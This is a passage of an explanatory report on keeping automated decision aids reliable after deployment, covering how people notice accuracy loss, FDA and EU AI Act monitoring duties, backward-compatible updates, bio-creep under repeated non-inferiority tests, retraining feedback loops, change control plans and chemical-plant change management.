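A service would need fewer monitoring charts if the people who use a tool every day could tell when it was getting worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. In the experiment, 60 people looked for scratches on simulated smartphone screens using an automated aid. They first learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

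The results give the loss of reliability at which half of participants would have reported a failure:

| Trials completed | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

An aid whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% makes twice as many errors, yet only about half of participants would have reported it after 40 trials. By the end, people needed a larger drop in accuracy before they reported the aid that had started out better. According to the fitted model, a typical participant also had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline in the 75% aid when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid, so reporting smaller drops in the worse aid doesn't mean they judged it more accurately. People seem to have been quicker to report a decline in an aid they already distrusted.

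The experiment doesn't show whether operators notice a decline unprompted, because the researchers told participants to watch for one. Participants also checked every answer as they went. A busy radiologist who isn't expecting a change and learns of most missed cancers months later would probably do worse. A rise in errors from 2% to 4% is also smaller than the drop in accuracy that half of participants would have reported after 100 trials with the 90% aid.

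Staff at the Bern unit noticed without prompting that BEACON raised many alarms just after patients arrived, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Those alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors. But nobody noticed the falling scores of patients without recent blood tests until researchers analysed the records. The evidence is limited, but operators may be better at noticing when a tool bothers them than when it wrongly reassures them.

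### Who has to monitor

In the United States, manufacturers must file the incident reports described earlier. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. General quality rules also require manufacturers to investigate complaints. The FDA can set monitoring conditions for a particular device, but it doesn't require every manufacturer of an AI device to keep measuring its accuracy. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research into ways of detecting changed inputs and tracking outputs, but it doesn't oblige manufacturers to use them.

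The EU's AI Act goes further and will require developers of high-risk systems to follow a monitoring plan, collect performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them according to the developer's instructions, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and suspend use if they find a serious risk.

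These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply. The later one covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Those laws already require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale. A chemical plant's alarm tool may fall outside both groups, which would leave the plant to set its own rules.

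American hospitals and manufacturers disagree about who should monitor AI devices after deployment. The FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked how to monitor them, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to make manufacturers responsible, because many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff and can't see how the models work. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring. Manufacturers' groups oppose universal requirements and say existing quality rules can cover the risk. Patients asked for open reporting and for measures that include extra visits, unnecessary tests and distress.

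The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also argued that models that don't update themselves may not need monitoring after sale. The Clalit case is good evidence against this, because a new test kit caused the problem there, not a change to the model.

A developer can pool results from many sites, but it may not know that a hospital has changed its test kit, or which of that hospital's patients later fell ill. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that developers track drift and that the organisations using a tool check whether it is safe in their own work. This division is sensible, provided the hospital sends the developer the outcomes and the developer tells the hospital what it finds.

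*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, takes its title from the risk that neither the vendor nor the hospital will do the monitoring. Clalit largely avoided this risk by monitoring the inputs itself. A hospital that buys its software can use the contract to divide the monitoring work, name a person responsible for each signal, and set a deadline for the first results.

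## Updating the tool without making it worse

When a service finds that a tool has become less accurate, the service will usually want to update it. An update can introduce new errors, and a test that reports only average performance may hide them.

### The update cycle

Suppose the plant and the developer want to fix the failure recorded earlier, in which a frozen flow sensor makes the alarm tool rank the crucial alarm too low. They first collect errors from the failure records, and also from a random sample of ordinary cases, because the records contain only errors that somebody noticed. Then they look for the cause. If the tool treats a frozen reading as a real one, adding a check for readings that never change may be enough. A check is easier to test than retraining, which can change the tool's answers in cases unrelated to the sensor.

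The developer then runs the old and new versions on the same cases. These should include the failures that prompted the update. They should also include fresh cases, since the developer may have adjusted the new version until it got the known failures right. Next, the plant can run the new version silently on live alarms while engineers keep using the old one. The FDA is considering this method, called shadow deployment, for testing medical devices that use generative AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

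If the new version does well, a few sites should get it first. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a network that introduced prediction models at its main hospital, where doctors reviewed the predictions every week and commented on each one. That was a first release, but the same arrangement would suit an update. A pilot will miss rare problems, though. 600 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 0.5%, by the earlier rule for error-free tests.

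The plant should also keep the old version and its settings installed, and decide before the release which results would make it switch back.

### New errors behind a better average

Suppose an update raises a tool's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 93%. It fixes 60 of the old version's 100 errors and adds 30 new ones. If staff had learned where the old version went wrong, they might catch 80% of the familiar errors but only 10% of the new ones:

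| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 40 |
| New errors | 0 | 30 |
| Errors that staff catch | 80 | 35 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 35 |

The update reduces the tool's errors from 100 to 70, but more errors get past staff. Staff would have to catch 60% of the new errors to do as well as before. The update is still a clear improvement if nobody checks the tool's answers.

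Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with online workers. Each worker judged whether 150 simulated objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also get the right answer without the AI, but that earned nothing. The AI's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

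Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version that made no new errors, and they did better than they would have with no update. Others got a version that failed on objects the old one had judged correctly, and they did worse.

The payments help explain why. A worker who knew exactly where the AI failed could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the update offered little gain. If it moved all the errors to objects on which the worker trusted the AI, the same strategy would earn only 0.2 cents per object.

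The task was artificial, and the workers' performance stabilised again as they learned the new pattern. But they saw the result of each decision immediately. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, so relearning could take much longer.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

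In the example with 1,000 cases, *C* is 870/900, or 96.7%. The researchers also trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Most real updates probably change less, because few developers would release a tool trained on 200 examples.

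Developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training:

*L*(total) = *L*(new) + *λ* × [old version was right] × *L*(new).

Here *L*(new) is the usual penalty for a poor prediction, and the bracket equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. With *λ* = 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts double. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant a larger loss.

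Later work adapted this approach to individual users and to risk scores. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Personalized updates would be awkward in a hospital, because several versions would need testing and two colleagues could get different answers for the same patient. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) examines whether a new version of a model that ranks patients by risk still correctly orders the pairs of patients that the old version ordered correctly.

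An easier step is to tell staff what has changed. The developer already has the list of 30 new errors. If 25 of them involve women with breast implants, the developer could warn radiologists about most of the errors with one sentence in the release notes.

### Gradual decline through repeated tests

Suppose each new version has to pass a non-inferiority test against the one before it, with a margin of 2 percentage points of sensitivity. Five updates could then lower sensitivity from 85% to 83%, 81%, 79%, 77% and 75%, with every version passing.

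That is the worst case, since a version that is truly 2 points worse would rarely pass a well-run test. But a version that is 1 point worse could pass routinely if the test were large enough, and ten such updates would add up to the same loss. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several release rules with a 5-point margin. In one simulation, each proposed version slightly improved either sensitivity or specificity and worsened the other by twice as much. When a new version had to pass only against the one in use, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over about nine updates. When it had to pass against every earlier release, both stayed at about 78%.

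Comparing each version only with the original can also let the tool get worse. A tool that has improved from 80% to 90% could fall back to 80% and still pass. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% when each version was compared only with the original, and at 79.9% when it was compared with every earlier release.

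These are the main rules the researchers considered:

| Release rule | What it prevents | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the version in use | A large drop in one update | Many small drops |
| Compare with the original | A fall far below the original | Loss of later gains |
| Compare with every earlier release | Many small drops and the loss of gains | Good updates may take longer to pass |
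| Limit the expected number of bad releases over a series of tests | Bad versions that pass by luck because the developer keeps trying | Good updates may take longer to pass |
| Test on newly collected cases | Versions that fit only the old test cases | The service has to wait for new cases |

The delay can lower sensitivity in the meantime. In a simulation where a developer kept retraining a weak model on more data, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the strictest rule and 92.2% when every update went straight into use. Sensitivity ended at about 95% in both cases. Strict rules therefore make more sense for a tool that already works well than for one that is improving quickly.

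The rules also assume that a version that is better today will still be better next year. When Feng and colleagues varied the versions' relative performance over time, average sensitivity was 68.7% under the strict rule and 71.2% with no updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to design release rules for changing populations.

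### Retraining on records that the tool has changed

A successful warning can make a tool look inaccurate, as in the earlier example of prevented deteriorations. Retraining the tool on those records can make it actually inaccurate.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of blood results deteriorate without early treatment. The tool warns doctors about these patients, the doctors treat them, and only 15% deteriorate. A new version trained on that year's records will put the risk for this pattern at 15%. If the tool warns only above 30%, it will stop warning about these patients. Doctors may then treat them later, and 40% will deteriorate again. Retraining on the next year's records would bring the warning back, so the hospital could alternate between a useful version and a dangerous one.

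*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which a prediction leads to decisions that make it come true. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays high, and that a fall in accuracy may mean the model is helping. A hospital therefore can't judge an update only by how well it predicts recent records.

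Never retraining a model is also a poor choice. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of changes such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones. It also cites research on feedback loops in which retraining on all past data was more robust than updating on recent data alone.

In the example, using all the data only delays the problem. With equal numbers of patients each year, two years of records from before the tool and one from after give an average risk of 31.7%, just high enough to keep the warning. Another year with the tool lowers it to 27.5%, and the warning disappears.

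A more direct correction is to hide the tool's score for a random hold-out group of patients, as in the monitoring remedy described earlier, and retrain on their records. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updates need current data on care without the tool. But the harm to patients can be severe. If a hold-out group contained 100 patients with the dangerous blood results, about 25 more of them would deteriorate than if their doctors had received the warnings. From this group, the hospital could estimate the untreated risk only to within about 10 percentage points.

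The alternative is causal modelling, which uses records of who received treatment to estimate what would have happened without it. This withholds nothing from patients, but the estimates can be badly wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. It still seems the better first choice for a tool whose warnings prevent serious harm. A control room has an easier option, because engineers can work through simulated failures without the alarm tool and nobody gets hurt.

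### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device generally has to file a new submission with the FDA. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan doesn't allow a device to learn on its own, take on new uses or have its model replaced without restriction, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

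*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such a plan for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Among the plans that specified how the manufacturer would notify users, 70% listed changes to labels or instructions and only 33% listed a message in the software itself, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A radiologist who has learned the old version's weaknesses could easily miss a change to the instructions.

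*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with such plans. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or said how much drift would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital choosing a device can't see them.

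Fibresolve looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and was updated under such a plan. Its first version used only CT scans. The second also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

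| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients correctly passed | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Since each version gave a yes-or-no answer, these figures mean that the update fixed 8 errors and added 2. The compatibility score is therefore 99.1%. A split of 8 to 2 could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.11).

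The plan allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so the new version could have missed about 8 more of the 83 patients and stayed within it. The actual result would also have met a 2-point margin. An update has to pass this comparison and also meet the original study's targets of more than 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. These fixed targets limit gradual decline, but the sensitivity target is 11 points below the first version's result.

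Using the same patients made the comparison more precise. But if the company keeps choosing new versions by their results on those 300 people, the scores could rise without any benefit to new patients. The product still uses the first version for patients with missing data, which should also make it easier to switch back.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law. Changes that the developer defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy one law and still need approval under the other. The postponement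 of the Act's high-risk duties gives regulators some time to resolve this.

### When the supplier changes the model

A change plan works best when the company that writes it also controls the model. Many newer tools send their inputs to a general-purpose language model that another company runs. That company can change the model at any time, and the tool's developer may find out only when the answers change.

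The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from having the manufacturer document a supplier's change internally to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The FDA also asked whether suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. Device makers would still have to show that their products are safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

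The paper is not policy and has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no regulated device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the problem is still mostly in the future for those devices. Tools the FDA doesn't regulate, such as a plant's maintenance assistant, already face it.

Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that existing quality rules call for testing after a design change, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. A plant could therefore also test on a schedule, for example by running the same 500 maintenance questions every week and comparing the answers with those an engineer has approved. It should run each question several times because these models can answer similar prompts differently (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled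 Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

A better protection is a contract that keeps the plant on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. The contract also needs a notice period long enough for that testing. If testing takes eight weeks and the supplier can withdraw the old version with four weeks' notice, the plant will have to use a model it hasn't finished testing or go without one for a month. It also won't be able to switch back to the old version. A plant that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers avoids this problem, but has to maintain the model and keep it secure.

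### Change control at a chemical plant

Chemical plants have long had to manage risky changes. In 1974, engineers at a plant in Flixborough, England, bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed or tested. The pipe failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard now covers such changes at plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical reason for the change, the effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. A "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the old pump's specification, is exempt.

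A plant should review a retrained alarm tool as a change, even if the developer describes the update as routine. The retrained model may have the same inputs, the same screen and perhaps a better average, but it can fail on different cases from the old model, even when their accuracy is the same. It shouldn't be treated as a replacement in kind, such as a new pump that is built to the same specification as the old one and should behave almost identically.

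Unlike the medical rules, the chemical rules don't set a statistical test that new equipment has to pass, but they do more to prepare staff. The plant must inform and train the affected workers before it starts up the changed process, whereas a medical device maker may just revise the instructions. For the alarm tool, the crew could spend an hour on the simulator before the release, working through failures that the old version ranked correctly and the new one gets wrong.
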